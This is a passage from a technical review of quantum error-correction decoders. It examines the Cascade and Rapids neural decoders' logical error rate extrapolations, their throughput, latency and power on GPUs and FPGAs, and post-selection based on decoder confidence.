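A better measuring circuit might raise the final exponent. *High-performance syndrome extraction circuits for quantum codes* (2026) proves that "non-interleaved" circuits, a class that leaves out some schedules, cannot reach a circuit distance of 12, and describes a circuit that may reach 11. A distance of 11 would rule out five-fault failures for an ideal decoder and bring the exponent back to 6.

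### What happens at lower noise

The choice of slope makes a very large difference when p falls to 0.01%. The table starts from Cascade's rate of 10⁻¹⁰ at p = 0.1%, except in the last row, which uses IBM's count for one error type.

| Assumption | P_L at p = 0.01% |
|---|---|
| The steep slope of 10.8 continues | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| The fitted lower slope of 6.4 continues | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| The distance formula's exponent of 6 applies | 10⁻¹⁶ |
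| Five-fault failures alone | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

With both error types included, the last row becomes about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Under IBM's count, the steep slope alone predicts an error rate more than 50,000 times too low. Even if using both types of check left only one in 1,000 of the five-fault failures, the slope's prediction would still be about 50 times too low.

With that count, the fitted slope of 6.4 also gives a figure below the minimum, but only by a factor of two. If Cascade corrects every set of up to five faults that an ideal decoder can, its remaining failures involve at least six faults and shrink at least a millionfold. Its total rate for one error type would then be at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If it misses some five-fault sets that an ideal decoder would correct, the rate could approach 10⁻¹⁵. All these rates are extremely low, and the differences matter mainly to designers judging how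 much a tenfold improvement in hardware is worth.

Beverland and colleagues developed two further methods for this range, because ordinary simulation can't reach it. One estimates the failure spectrum f(w), the fraction of all sets of w faults that make the decoder fail. A simulation can place exactly 30 faults in the circuit, for example, and count the failures, instead of waiting for rare combinations to occur by chance. The overall failure probability is then

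P = Σ f(w) × (probability of exactly w faults).

This differs from the sum over N(w) because f(w) includes larger sets that merely contain a smaller fatal one. For small w, failures are again too rare to sample, so the researchers fit a smooth five-parameter curve that allows for two different slopes.

The other method, called splitting, starts from failures found at high noise and changes one fault at a time, keeping only changes that still make the decoder fail. Repeating this at lower noise levels gives the ratio between the failure rates at neighboring levels. Multiplying the high-noise failure rate by these ratios gives rates too low to measure by direct simulation. The random changes can get stuck among similar failures, and the method didn't give usable results for the 288-qubit code. On the Gross code, its estimates had large uncertainties at low noise but agreed with the fitted curve.

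A fit can match all the available data and still be wrong at lower noise levels, so agreement between methods matters here. In one test on the Gross code, Beverland and colleagues fitted a common formula to ordinary simulation results and compared it with their failure-spectrum fit. The two fits agreed where there were data but diverged at lower noise.

### IBM's estimate for the 288-qubit code

An earlier IBM estimate shows how misleading a steep slope can be. In *Tour de gross*, Yoder, Schoute and colleagues (2025) designed a modular quantum computer around the Gross code and the ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ code, which IBM calls the two-gross code. They used Relay-BP as the decoder to estimate how often a block of 12 logical qubits fails per cycle when it only stores data.

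| Code | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Gross code | 10⁻⁸·⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴·⁸ |
| Two-gross code | 10⁻²⁰·¹ | 10⁻³⁸·³ |

These figures come from fitting a curve with only two parameters to the failure spectrum. The curve has a single slope and starts at half the assumed circuit distance, which was 10 for the Gross code and 18 for the two-gross code. If the data all come from the steep part, the curve cannot flatten below it. Between the two noise levels, the two-gross estimate falls with an exponent of about 18, twice the 9 implied by the assumed circuit distance at very low noise.

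The later counts don't support the estimate of 10⁻²⁰ at p = 0.1%. Beverland and colleagues found about 2.3 × 10²³ nine-fault failures per error type for the two-gross code. Multiplying by (p/15)⁹ and dividing by 18 cycles gives 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per cycle, or 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for both types together. That is about 80,000 times the earlier estimate. Even an ideal decoder would have this failure rate, although a decoder that uses both types of check could do better.

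Beverland and colleagues report that Relay-BP's failure spectrum for the bicycle codes approaches a level well above the ideal one, and they conclude that there is considerable room for a better decoder. Putting their five fitted parameters into the formula for P gives a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per cycle at p = 0.1%, roughly two billion times the estimate in *Tour de gross*. This rate is itself an extrapolation and applies when the two error types are decoded separately, but no plausible gain from decoding them jointly would close a gap that large.

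Cascade's measurements support the same conclusion. On the two-gross code, Cascade makes about 10⁻¹⁰ errors per logical qubit per cycle at p = 0.2%. To reach IBM's estimate at p = 0.1%, the error rate would have to fall by a factor of 150 billion when p halves, which requires an exponent of 37. The largest exponent in IBM's later fit for Relay-BP is 27, and it applies only near the threshold.

No decoder can reach the earlier estimate of 10⁻³⁸·³ failures per cycle at p = 0.01%. Cheng and colleagues proved that the two-gross code's standard circuit has a distance of 16, not 18, even with only one noisy cycle. A fatal set of 16 faults can be split into two halves of eight in 6,435 ways, and every decoder fails on at least one half of each pair. Each half has a probability of at least (p/15)⁸, so a single such set contributes at least 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸ failures per cycle. That is five times the estimate,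 before counting the many shifted copies of the set elsewhere on the torus. Because eight faults can cause a failure, the final exponent is 8, and the count of nine-fault failures leaves out the eight-fault ones.

Cheng and colleagues found alternatives to the standard schedule that reach distance 18 with one noisy cycle, though each cycle takes one more time step. They also checked distances from 26 recent papers and found that 10 gave at least one value above the true distance, usually as an upper bound.

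Yoder and colleagues warned against reading too much into the two-gross figure. They called for tests of its accuracy and said that a circuit distance below 18 wouldn't surprise them. They attributed the low rate to the small number of lowest-weight logical operators, 336 compared with 875,178 for the toric code of the same distance. This reasoning, which also appears in the Cascade paper, is sound. The mistake is assuming that the steep slope continues so far down.

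### How new the waterfall is

The abstract of the Cascade paper calls the waterfall "novel", and the main text states that nobody had previously studied the two-slope structure in quantum codes. But the paper also mentions signs of similar behavior in earlier quantum work. On the project page, Gu and colleagues use the more cautious word "under-explored", which fits the history better, and acknowledge that the literature on quantum codes had noted the effect.

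The basic pattern comes from classical LDPC codes, where a steep fall in errors followed by a flatter stretch is textbook material. For quantum codes, an early precedent is Watson and Barrett (2013), in *Logical Error Rate Scaling of the Toric Code*. They simulated toric codes with data-qubit noise, using ten million runs for each setting, and found two regimes below the threshold. Near the threshold, the failure rate followed

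P = A exp(−a (p_c − p)^ν L),

where L is the distance, p_c is the threshold, and A, a and ν are fitted constants. At very low noise, they instead calculated the failure rate by counting the smallest failing patterns, much as IBM did later.

Watson and Barrett found a slightly different effect. Their first formula still gives a positive failure rate at p = 0, so extending it to very low noise makes the code look worse than it is, while extending the Gross code's waterfall makes that code look better than it is. They showed that one law doesn't cover all noise levels and that counting works at the lowest ones, but they didn't show that high-weight failures can make the slope far steeper than the distance formula gives.

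Closer parallels appeared in work on LDPC codes. Komoto and Kasai (2025), in *Sharp Error-Rate Transitions in Quantum QC-LDPC Codes under Joint BP Decoding*, found error rates that drop more steeply as the codes get longer, followed by an error floor. They also cite a 2009 study of quantum turbo codes, another family borrowed from classical communications, as an example of waterfall behavior. Their simulations used codes of up to thousands of qubits and assumed perfect checks. They attribute their floor to small structures that trap BP, a flaw in the decoder, whereas the Gross code has its lower slope because some sets of five faults defeat even an ideal decoder.

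*Stairway Codes* (2026), which appeared a month before the Cascade paper, reports that errors under circuit-level noise fall significantly faster than the circuit distance implies. It gives the same explanation, attributing the faster fall to high-weight errors near the threshold.

The strongest precedent is *Fail fast*, in which Beverland and colleagues explain that enough failure modes above the minimum weight could cause a change from one slope to another. Their fits to the bicycle codes show such changes. The Cascade paper doesn't cite their study. The table gives their fitted slopes of f(w) for Relay-BP and for BP-LSD, a faster relative of BP+OSD. These roughly match the slopes of P_L when a run contains many faults. The last column gives the noise level at which the average number of faults equals the number at the bend.

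| Code | Decoder | Slope with few faults | Slope with many faults | Bend at p of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟦72, 12, 6⟧ | Relay-BP | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.23% |
| Gross code | BP-LSD | 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.23% |
| Gross code | Relay-BP | 4.2 | 12 | 0.28% |
| ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ | BP-LSD | 8.7 | 18 | 0.79% |
| ⟦288, 12, 18⟧ | Relay-BP | 7.2 | 27 | 0.54% |

Relay-BP already shows the steep slope on the Gross code, at about the same noise level as Cascade. The effect is barely present on the smallest code and very strong on the largest. BP-LSD shows a weaker version. This supports Gu and colleagues' argument that a poor decoder hides the waterfall, but contradicts their claim that existing decoders weren't accurate enough to reveal it.

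The two decoders differ more below the bend. Relay-BP fails on some sets of four faults on the Gross code, so its slope must eventually fall to 4 or less. *Low-weight quantum syndrome errors in belief propagation decoding* (2026) shows one low-weight error that Relay-BP still hadn't corrected after 200 legs and more than 12,000 rounds of BP. Cascade therefore probably does better at low noise because it corrects more of the small sets of faults, so its curve stays steep further down before the slope falls.

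The fitted values imply that Relay-BP, when it decodes the two error types separately, makes about 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ errors of one type per logical qubit per cycle on the Gross code at p = 0.1%. Gu and colleagues measured almost the same rate for Relay-BP, so their headline factor of 17 is probably an advantage over the separate version, not the more accurate joint one.

Tesseract must also show the steep slope wherever its error rates match Cascade's, and it was available a year earlier. But it was too slow to follow the curve down to 10⁻¹⁰ by direct simulation, and IBM relied on fits and splitting for that range. Cascade made it practical to simulate enough runs to measure the Gross code's curve directly down to about p = 0.1%, where IBM had only been able to extrapolate.

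## Making the decoder fast enough

Cascade was fast enough to make the waterfall measurable because it decoded many simulated runs at once. Decoding is much slower when a quantum computer needs a single result. On one H200 GPU, Gu and colleagues report that a syndrome decoded alone takes about 40 microseconds per cycle. In large batches, the average falls by up to a factor of 100, to roughly 0.4 microseconds per cycle.

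### Latency and throughput on a graphics processor

Cascade takes in a complete block of cycles before it returns a result, so the full wait is longer than 40 microseconds. For a 19-cycle syndrome, it is about 0.76 milliseconds. A trapped-ion or neutral-atom machine completes at most about one cycle in that time, while a superconducting chip completes about 760. GPUs are already fast enough for trapped ions. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes a GPU that ran BP+OSD in real time alongside a trapped-ion processor.

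Batching lowers the average decoding time per syndrome but lengthens the wait for each result. If a GPU decodes 1,000 syndromes of 19 cycles together, at an average of 0.4 microseconds per cycle, the batch takes 1,000 × 19 × 0.4 microseconds, or 7.6 milliseconds, and all the results arrive at the end. Each syndrome waits ten times as long as it would alone, although the GPU decodes 100 times as many per second.

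The batched figure matters for simulations, experiments that only store data, and long stretches of Clifford gates, because the decoder can process the record later. The single-syndrome figure matters whenever a measurement result decides the next operation. At 0.4 microseconds per cycle, one GPU would have enough throughput for two superconducting code blocks, but its answers would arrive milliseconds late.

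Two processors with similar throughput can also differ widely in latency. In *Engineering Low-Latency, High-Throughput Quantum Decoders on NVIDIA GPUs*, Markidis, Pennati and Peng (2026) ran Relay-BP on a data-center GPU and a consumer graphics card. The consumer card reached 91% of the data-center GPU's highest throughput, and its median latency was 8.9 times shorter.

Descriptions of Cascade often don't distinguish latency from throughput. In their April paper, Gu and colleagues claim three to five orders of magnitude higher throughput, but in their conference abstract they claim the same factor for "latency", compared with a near-optimal search decoder. If Tesseract takes a second for a 12-cycle shot and Cascade takes 40 microseconds per cycle, the waiting times differ by a factor of about 2,000. Five orders of magnitude would require batching. Their project page describes the same factor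 once as "faster" and once as "higher throughput". The Quantum Insider's summary calls the speeds "microsecond-scale", which fits only the batched figure.

### The claim of 3,000 to 100,000 times higher throughput

Gu and colleagues report that Cascade's throughput is 3,000 to 100,000 times that of existing decoders. They ran Cascade in batches on a whole GPU and the other decoders on a single processor thread. One of their charts plots Cascade's batched times on the same axis as the other decoders' single-syndrome times. The reported speedup therefore reflects the hardware and batching as well as the algorithm.

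Conventional decoders can gain as much speed by moving to a GPU. Howe and colleagues at Nvidia built TCBP-JOBS, a search decoder that is about as accurate as Tesseract at p = 0.1% to 0.4%. It runs ten rounds of BP, then uses a neural network with only 529 weights to turn the history of BP's estimates into a probability for each possible error. It then starts 16 searches in parallel, each from a slightly different ranking of the errors. On one GPU, it decoded a benchmark of 24.2 million shots in 45 minutes, while Tesseract had taken 130,257 thread-hours. That is about 174,000 times faster than Tesseract on a single thread, but only about 2,700 times faster than on a 64-core server.

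When decoding one syndrome at a time, TCBP-JOBS takes 4.1 milliseconds for 12 cycles of the Gross code at p = 0.2%. At 40 microseconds per cycle, Cascade would take about 0.5 milliseconds for the same 12 cycles, roughly eight times faster. The comparison is rough because the GPUs differ and Gu and colleagues plot single-syndrome times only for surface codes.

Relay-BP has also been timed in batches, so it can be compared with Cascade's batched results. In *Scaling Pêlagos*, Tang, Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran the joint version of Relay-BP on AMD's data-center GPUs in batches of 1,024. For the Gross code at p = 0.3%, one GPU decoded 465 to 617 syndromes per second, or one cycle every 135 to 180 microseconds. Cascade's best batched time per cycle is 300 to 450 times shorter. However, timings for the large re-implemented network in *CoDecoder* suggest a slower speed of about 15 microseconds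 per cycle on the Gross code, which would cut the advantage to about a factor of ten. Relay-BP also speeds up at lower noise because it needs fewer rounds, while Cascade does the same amount of computation for every syndrome.

Cascade therefore does have higher throughput, but when the comparison is between GPUs, the advantage looks more like a factor of ten to a few hundred. *High-Throughput Normalized Min-Sum Belief Propagation Decoding for Quantum LDPC Codes* (2026) is more careful about a similar comparison. It reports that 2,560 small processors next to the memory decoded eight times as many syndromes per second as 16 processor threads, and attributes the gain to how many syndromes were decoded at once rather than how powerful each processor was.

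GPU timings are also a poor guide to how fast a decoder can run on a chip designed for it. In Tang and colleagues' runs, a round of BP took 20 to 28 microseconds on average. On IBM's programmable chip, it takes 24 nanoseconds, about a thousand times less, partly because that chip handles only one error type at a time.

### The April estimate for a dedicated chip

Gu and colleagues estimated how fast Cascade could run on such hardware. They counted multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. In every block, each check needs

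2H²/b + K(H/b)² MACs,

where H is the length of the lists, b = 4 is the factor by which the block shrinks them, and K is the number of positions that the convolution combines. The first term covers the shrinking and expanding steps, and the second covers the convolution. For the distance-19 surface code, H is 256 and K is 27, and each cycle passes 360 checks through 19 blocks.

| | Standard convolution | Depthwise convolution |
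|---|---|---|
| Shrinking and expanding, per check and block | 32,768 | 32,768 |
| Convolution, per check and block | 110,592 | 1,728 |
| Total per cycle | 981 million | 236 million |
| Time at 133 trillion MACs per second | 7.4 microseconds | 1.8 microseconds |

A depthwise convolution treats each number in the list separately. The shortened lists have 64 numbers, so combining 27 positions takes 27 × 64 MACs instead of 27 × 64 × 64. This cuts the convolution's MACs by a factor of 64, but the total falls only about fourfold because the shrinking and expanding steps take as many MACs as before.

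The speed in the last row is the peak rating of AMD's Versal AI Core chip for 8-bit numbers. Gu and colleagues estimate that standard convolutions would take about 10 microseconds per cycle, ten times too slow for a superconducting processor. They count each MAC as one operation, but chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, which would double the times in the table. The times are also "roofline" estimates, which assume that every multiplier is always busy.

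A narrower depthwise network with H = 128 would take about 0.5 microseconds by the same method, or about 1 microsecond if a MAC counts as two operations. But the network that reached an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ on the Gross code is much larger, with H = 512 and 14 blocks. With K = 24, the value for bicycle codes, it needs about 1.06 billion MACs per cycle, which would take about 8 microseconds on the same chip. The April results therefore don't show that one network can be both that accurate and fast enough for superconducting qubits.

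Gu and colleagues tested only one part of this hardware study, the number format. They converted a trained network to 8-bit floating-point numbers without retraining it, and the logical error rate didn't measurably change at any noise level. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier takes up about a sixteenth of the area of a 32-bit one. Depthwise convolutions bring the total saving to about 60-fold.

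Gu and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the smooth, regular values inside a convolutional network. They say attention layers usually need special treatment. Belief propagation also works with low-precision numbers. Markidis and colleagues halved Relay-BP's average decoding time on a 90-qubit bicycle code by switching from 32-bit to 8-bit messages, with a negligible increase in logical errors.

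### How Rapids works

Jin and colleagues designed Rapids and its circuit together for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring the user can configure.

A live decoder has to handle a continuous stream, so designers usually cut it into overlapping windows. Each window includes extra cycles on both sides for context, and the decoder keeps only its result for the middle. Several processors can decode different windows in parallel, but they decode the overlaps more than once, and their results have to agree where the windows meet.

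A convolutional network already contains such windows. Each block combines a cycle with the one before and the one after, so after 17 blocks the result for each cycle depends only on a 35-cycle window, made up of that cycle and the 17 on either side. Neighboring windows share intermediate results, so the network doesn't repeat work or have to reconcile separate answers.

The readout has to combine evidence from all cycles, however long the computation lasts. For each cycle, Rapids pools the lists over the support of the logical operator and passes the result to a gated recurrent unit, a small network that updates a running summary. After the last cycle, the summary gives the probability that the logical value flipped. Because the summary has a fixed size, a decoder trained on 57 cycles can run for thousands.

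Most of the savings come from sparse layers. Rapids uses depthwise convolutions to combine neighboring positions, so it needs separate steps to mix the numbers within each list. An ordinary matrix for mixing 64 numbers has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. A Monarch matrix mixes them in two stages. For example, it can split them into four groups of 16 and mix the numbers within each group. It then rearranges them so that every new group contains some from each old one, and mixes within the groups again. Every input can still affect every output, but the two stages together have only 2 × 4 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 weights.

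Jin and colleagues tested this choice at distance 9 by comparing networks that each need about 8 million arithmetic operations per cycle. The sparsest network with lists of 128 numbers made two-thirds as many errors as one that had lists of 64 numbers and was three times as dense. They suggest this is probably because longer lists can hold more information about each position.

The mixing weights are 4-bit integers that never change after training, so the chip doesn't need general-purpose multipliers for them. The design tools turn each multiplication into shifts and additions. To multiply a binary number by 5, for instance, the circuit shifts it two places left, which multiplies it by 4, and adds the original number. Jin and colleagues also train the network in the chip's integer arithmetic, so it can learn to compensate for the rounding, whereas Cascade was converted to 8 bits only after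 training.

The convolutions use the FPGA's built-in multiplier units. Nine units handle each number in the list, each covering three of the 27 positions, and a tenth adds the block's input back in. At distance 19, with lists of 64 numbers and 17 blocks, the design uses 10,880 units, about three-quarters of those on the chip, AMD's VP1802. This leaves little room for a larger code or a wider network.

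Each block has its own section of the chip. Grid positions enter one per tick of the chip's clock. A block starts as soon as it has the neighbors it needs and passes on each result immediately, so all the blocks work at once on different parts of the stream. On-chip memory holds the rows and cycles that later positions need. The distance-19 grid has 20 × 20 = 400 positions and the clock runs at 423.7 MHz, so a cycle takes 400/423.7 = 0.944 microseconds.

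### Speed and accuracy on the surface code

The table shows some of the designs. The "fast" versions process several positions per tick, or one position per tick where the compact version needs four ticks.

| Design | FPGAs | Microseconds per cycle | Decision latency (microseconds) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface code, d = 11 | 1 | 0.26 | 3.9 | 26 |
| Surface code, d = 15 | 1 | 0.50 | 9.2 | 82 |
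| Surface code, d = 19 | 1 | 0.94 | 20.4 | 246 |
| Surface code, d = 19, fast | 2 | 0.49 | 13.0 | 216 |
| Color code, d = 15 | 1 | 0.67 | 14.8 | 109 |
| Color code, d = 15, fast | 2 | 0.17 | 6.3 | 110 |
| Gross code, lists of 128 | 2 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 111 |

At distance 19, one chip can just keep up with a superconducting processor, but its answer comes about 20 microseconds after the final readout. Jin and colleagues' model of the decision latency T shows where the time goes:

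T = [Lτ + L(64 + τ/(d + 1)) + 404] / f + (N − 1) × 0.29 microseconds.

Here L is the number of blocks, τ the number of clock ticks per cycle, f the clock frequency and N the number of FPGAs. The first term is there because each block needs data from the following cycle before it can finish the current one. With L = 17 and τ = 400, this takes 6,800 ticks, or 16 microseconds. The other terms in the bracket are for passing through the blocks and for the readout, and add 4.3 microseconds. Each additional FPGA adds 0.29 microseconds for its link.

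The distance-19 decoder alone takes 20 microseconds on one chip, twice the usual reaction budget, and 13 microseconds on two. This wouldn't cause a backlog, but every operation that waits for the decoder's output would take longer than resource estimates assume. The modeled time falls to about 10 microseconds with three chips and 9 with four, but never below about 8, because link delays eventually cancel the gains from adding chips.

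In simulations under SI1000 noise, the distance-19 decoder made 240 times fewer errors than union-find and nearly 10 times fewer than MWPM. Union-find is the natural comparison for hardware, since existing FPGA decoders use it or similar methods, and Jin and colleagues ran a software copy of one of them. The comparison with MWPM is more informative about accuracy, but it uses the plain version, which ignores correlations between bit and phase flips. In Gu and colleagues' tests under uniform noise, correlated matching gained a factor of about 14 over plain matching between distances 7 and 19. The noise models differ, so this doesn't predict how Rapids would compare with correlated matching, but its lead could be small or disappear.

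### The Gross code and the color code

On the Gross code, the most accurate Rapids design takes 0.33 microseconds per cycle and returns a correction within about 8 microseconds, which leaves roughly 2 microseconds of the usual time limit for readout and control. It makes 16 times fewer errors than real-time Relay-BP at p = 0.1%. This isn't directly comparable to Cascade's factor of 17, because the baseline here is a reduced Relay-BP that uses 4-bit numbers, decodes the two error types separately in 12-cycle windows, and stops at the first valid correction.

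Relay-BP is usually much faster than Rapids, which always takes 0.33 microseconds per cycle. At p = 0.1%, half of Relay-BP's windows need at most six rounds of BP, or about 0.02 microseconds per cycle. Six rounds is far below the budget of about 600 rounds per 12 cycles that Müller and colleagues set. But one window in a hundred needs at least 157 rounds, and one in a thousand needs at least 383, which takes more than 1.15 microseconds per cycle.

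This steadiness has limited value for a single block, because even 383 rounds take only 9.2 microseconds, slightly more than Rapids needs every time. It matters more when an operation depends on many blocks at once, because the operation has to wait for the slowest block to be decoded. With 100 blocks, about one operation in ten would include a block this slow to decode.

Another rival, GARI, takes 0.6 microseconds per cycle for the Gross code on a single FPGA, according to Howe and colleagues. It runs 24 randomized BP decoders together and matches Relay-BP's accuracy. Like Rapids, GARI is therefore fast enough for a superconducting Gross-code memory, and Rapids' main advantage is that it makes fewer errors.

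On the color code, the real-time version of AlphaQubit 2 remains more accurate than Rapids. Jin and colleagues trained larger networks at distance 9 to see whether more hardware could close the gap. These networks matched AlphaQubit 2's accuracy with about an eighth of its arithmetic operations per cycle, and made half as many errors when they used the same number of operations. The gap therefore seems to come from the network's size rather than its design. Rapids also handles larger color codes. Its distance-15 design returns a result in 6.3 microseconds, while the real-time AlphaQubit 2 only goes up to distance 9.

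### What ran on a physical chip

Jin and colleagues' FPGA figures come from "routed" designs, in which AMD's software has placed every circuit element and wire on a model of the VP1802 and calculated how fast the clock can run. This is much stronger evidence than a roofline estimate because it accounts for the layout and the limits of the wiring. However, they don't report running Rapids on a physical chip, and the routed designs don't test the chip under load, the cooling, or the connection to a quantum computer's control system.

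The other hardware figures are less direct. The link delay between chips comes from simulating the circuits, and the power figures come from simulated switching activity for SI1000 noise at p = 0.15% and one cycle per microsecond. The syndromes used to estimate the error rates are also simulated. Jin and colleagues have published the designs, so another group with the same chip could check the timings and power directly.

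For comparison, *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a recurrent network with 6-bit weights that did run on an FPGA connected to real qubits, but only for a 17-qubit, distance-3 code.

A custom chip would be smaller and faster, since it doesn't need the parts that make an FPGA configurable. Jin and colleagues estimate that the distance-19 decoder would occupy 7.4 square millimeters, compared with 1,341 for the VP1802's silicon. It would take 0.30 microseconds per cycle and return a result in 6.5 microseconds, within the usual 10-microsecond budget. This is the least certain of their hardware results, because they laid out a single block in a research model of a 7-nanometer manufacturing process and multiplied its area and power by the number of blocks.

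### Power

The distance-19 decoder draws about 250 watts for one logical qubit. Useful algorithms need thousands of logical qubits, each with its own continuously running decoder, so decoding would take thousands of FPGAs and several hundred kilowatts. Jin and colleagues compare this to tens of server racks.

The Gross-code decoder draws 111 watts for 12 logical qubits, or about 9 watts each. The 27-fold difference overstates the benefit of the Gross code, because a distance-19 surface code protects its qubit better. In the comparison that Howe and colleagues cite, the Gross code matches distance 15 at best. The distance-15 decoder draws 82 watts, so the difference at similar protection is about ninefold.

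Power consumption rises steeply with code distance, from 26 watts at distance 11 to 246 watts at distance 19, as the grid, the number of blocks and the length of the lists all grow. A decoder that reaches the same error rate with a smaller code therefore saves electricity as well as qubits.

Custom silicon would cut the distance-19 figure to about 10 watts by the same single-block estimate. If the Gross-code decoder's power fell in the same proportion, it would need about 0.4 watts per logical qubit, or less than a kilowatt for a machine with 2,000 logical qubits, but nobody has yet laid out a custom chip for the Gross code.

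## Using the decoder's confidence to discard doubtful results

For each logical qubit, Cascade gives a probability q that the stored value flipped. The answer is "flip" if q is above 50% and "no flip" otherwise, but a "no flip" answer is much safer when q is 1% than when it is 40%. If a quantum computer can discard the doubtful runs and repeat them, the runs it keeps will contain fewer errors. Gu and colleagues tested this on the ⟦72, 12, 6⟧ code, the smallest of their three bicycle codes.

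### Calibration

The predicted chance that an answer is wrong is q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. A decoder is calibrated if these predictions match what happens, so about 10% of the answers with a predicted 10% chance of error are wrong. Researchers test this with a reliability diagram. They group many simulated predictions by predicted probability and plot how often the event occurred in each group against the prediction. A calibrated decoder's points lie on the diagonal. If 20,000 answers have a predicted 10% chance of error, the decoder is too cautious if only 400 (2%) are wrong and overconfident if 4,000 (20%) are wrong.

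To be useful for discarding runs, a decoder must be less confident in its failures than in its successes. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, because a decoder that gave every run the average failure rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell good runs from bad ones. If the decoder does separate them, calibration lets the user choose a cutoff and predict how many errors will remain.

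Gu and colleagues trained Cascade for this code only at p = 0.55%, yet its points stay close to the diagonal at much lower noise. This is surprising because the correct probability depends on p, which the network isn't given. In the three-bit code, when both checks find a difference, the chance that bits 1 and 3 flipped instead of bit 2 is exactly p. A network trained at 0.55% would learn to report 0.55%. On a machine with p = 0.1%, the true chance would be only 0.1%, so the network would overstate the risk more than fivefold.

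Better training wouldn't solve this. Cross-entropy training pushes a network toward the correct probabilities for the noise in its training data, as Dentelski (2026) explains in *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps*. Dentelski checked this on a distance-3 surface code, where the exact probabilities can be computed. A graph neural network trained on a mixture of noise levels came very close to them, and much of the remaining difference was consistent with the network being trained on a mixture but tested at a single level.

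Gu and colleagues suggest, as "a possible explanation", that the density and clustering of detection events may indicate how severe the errors are, in a way that scales with the noise level. They don't report a test of this conjecture. It would explain why Cascade is more confident on sparse syndromes, but not why its probability for a given syndrome should be right at two different noise levels.

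The code's even distance may also help keep the network's probabilities correct at lower noise. The smallest failures of a distance-6 code typically involve choosing between two explanations with three faults each. When p falls, both become less likely by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. If most doubtful syndromes are ties of this kind, the probabilities would remain correct. This is also untested, but a reliability diagram for an odd-distance surface code, where the smallest failures aren't ties, could help check it.

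On real machines, noise drifts and errors can be correlated. *Decoder Model Compatibility Provides Information beyond the Logical Gap* (2026) warns that a decoder with a fixed noise model can then report miscalibrated confidence. It proposes also checking how well that noise model fits each syndrome record.

### What a quantum computer can afford to repeat

Post-selection means keeping only the runs that pass some test, here a minimum decoder confidence. It suits repeat-until-success protocols, which repeat an operation until it works. If a fraction a of attempts passes, the average number of attempts needed is 1/a.

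The main example is magic state distillation. Useful algorithms need non-Clifford gates, and a computer can perform each one by consuming a qubit specially prepared in a "magic state". Distillation turns several noisy magic states into fewer, cleaner ones (the 15-to-1 protocol uses fifteen to make one) and starts again if its own checks find an error. It happens away from the qubits that hold the computation's data, so a failed attempt wastes time but doesn't damage the data.

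Discarding can also help when the goal is an average over many runs, such as an estimate of a molecule's energy, because a discarded run can simply be replaced with another sample. Gu and colleagues suggest using Cascade's confidence when distilling magic states and entanglement, but they tested it only on stored qubits.

### The comparison with cluster-based selection

The standard measure of confidence is the logical gap g, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the most likely answer's total probability to that of the second most likely. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parity Push Post-Selection with Soft Parity Constraints for Quantum LDPC Codes* that, for one logical qubit and an ideal decoder, the chance of error is 1/(eᵍ + 1). A gap of 2.2 means a 10% chance of error, and a gap of 6.9 means 0.1%. On the surface code, matching can estimate the gap by decoding twice, forcing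 the opposite answer the second time. With 12 logical qubits, decoding once for each of the 4,096 possible answers is impractical.

*Efficient Post-Selection for General Quantum LDPC Codes* (Lee, English and Bartlett, 2025) avoids this by using a decoder that works in clusters, as union-find does. Large clusters suggest a doubtful result because they leave room for explanations with different logical effects. The main score is the square root of the sum of the squared cluster weights, divided by the total weight of all possible errors. If there are 1,000 possible errors of equal weight, two clusters of 30 and 40 errors score 0.05, while a single cluster of 70 scores 0.07. The computer discards runs that score above a chosen cutoff.

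Gu and colleagues compared Cascade with the cluster-based method at p = 0.55%. To reach an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻³ per cycle, Cascade could keep about 95% of runs and the cluster-based method only about 5%. Each accepted run would therefore take an average of 1.05 attempts with Cascade and 20 with the cluster-based method.

This is the most favorable setting for Cascade in several ways. The code is small, and the noise level is the one used for training. The remaining error rate is also far too high for a useful algorithm. On their project page, Gu and colleagues compare the 95% with "prior methods", but they include only one such method.

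The two methods may also have been solving different problems. Wills, Yoder and Chuang checked with Gu and report in *Forced Gap Post-Selection for Quantum LDPC Codes and their Operations* (2026) that Cascade's error rate in this test is for one particular logical qubit, whereas Lee, English and Bartlett's results count an error in any of the 12. A user who needs all 12 to be right has to discard a run if any of them is doubtful. If each qubit independently caused 5% of runs to be discarded, only 54% of runs would survive, and the average number of attempts would rise to 1.9. The increase would be smaller if the same runs tended to be doubtful for several qubits.

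The 20-fold difference also combines two effects. Cascade may make fewer errors before any runs are discarded, and it may be better at spotting the errors it makes. Dentelski shows how to separate these effects. On a distance-9 surface code at p = 0.5%, with 90% of runs kept, correlated matching made 0.44 times as many errors as the graph neural network. A factor of 0.74 came from better decoding and 0.60 from better selection. Gu and colleagues don't give this breakdown, so some of the cluster-based method's 20 attempts may be needed only because its decoder is weaker.

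At lower noise, the cluster-based method needs far fewer attempts. On the Gross code, Lee, English and Bartlett cut the logical error rate about a thousandfold by discarding 19% of runs at p = 0.3%, or only 1% at p = 0.1%. At p = 0.1%, that takes 1.01 attempts on average, so even a perfect method could reduce the total time by only 1%. On good hardware, better confidence estimates therefore help mainly by lowering the error rate further.

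### Newer methods

Several newer methods do much better than cluster scores. In *Graph Neural Post-selection for Quantum Error Correction*, Carty, Noszko and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a separate decoder will fail. On the 72-qubit code at p = 0.1%, using it to discard 10% of runs reduced errors about 3,700-fold (margin of error about 2,400 to 5,900), compared with about 70-fold for the cluster score.

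Other methods decode the same syndrome again under changed conditions:

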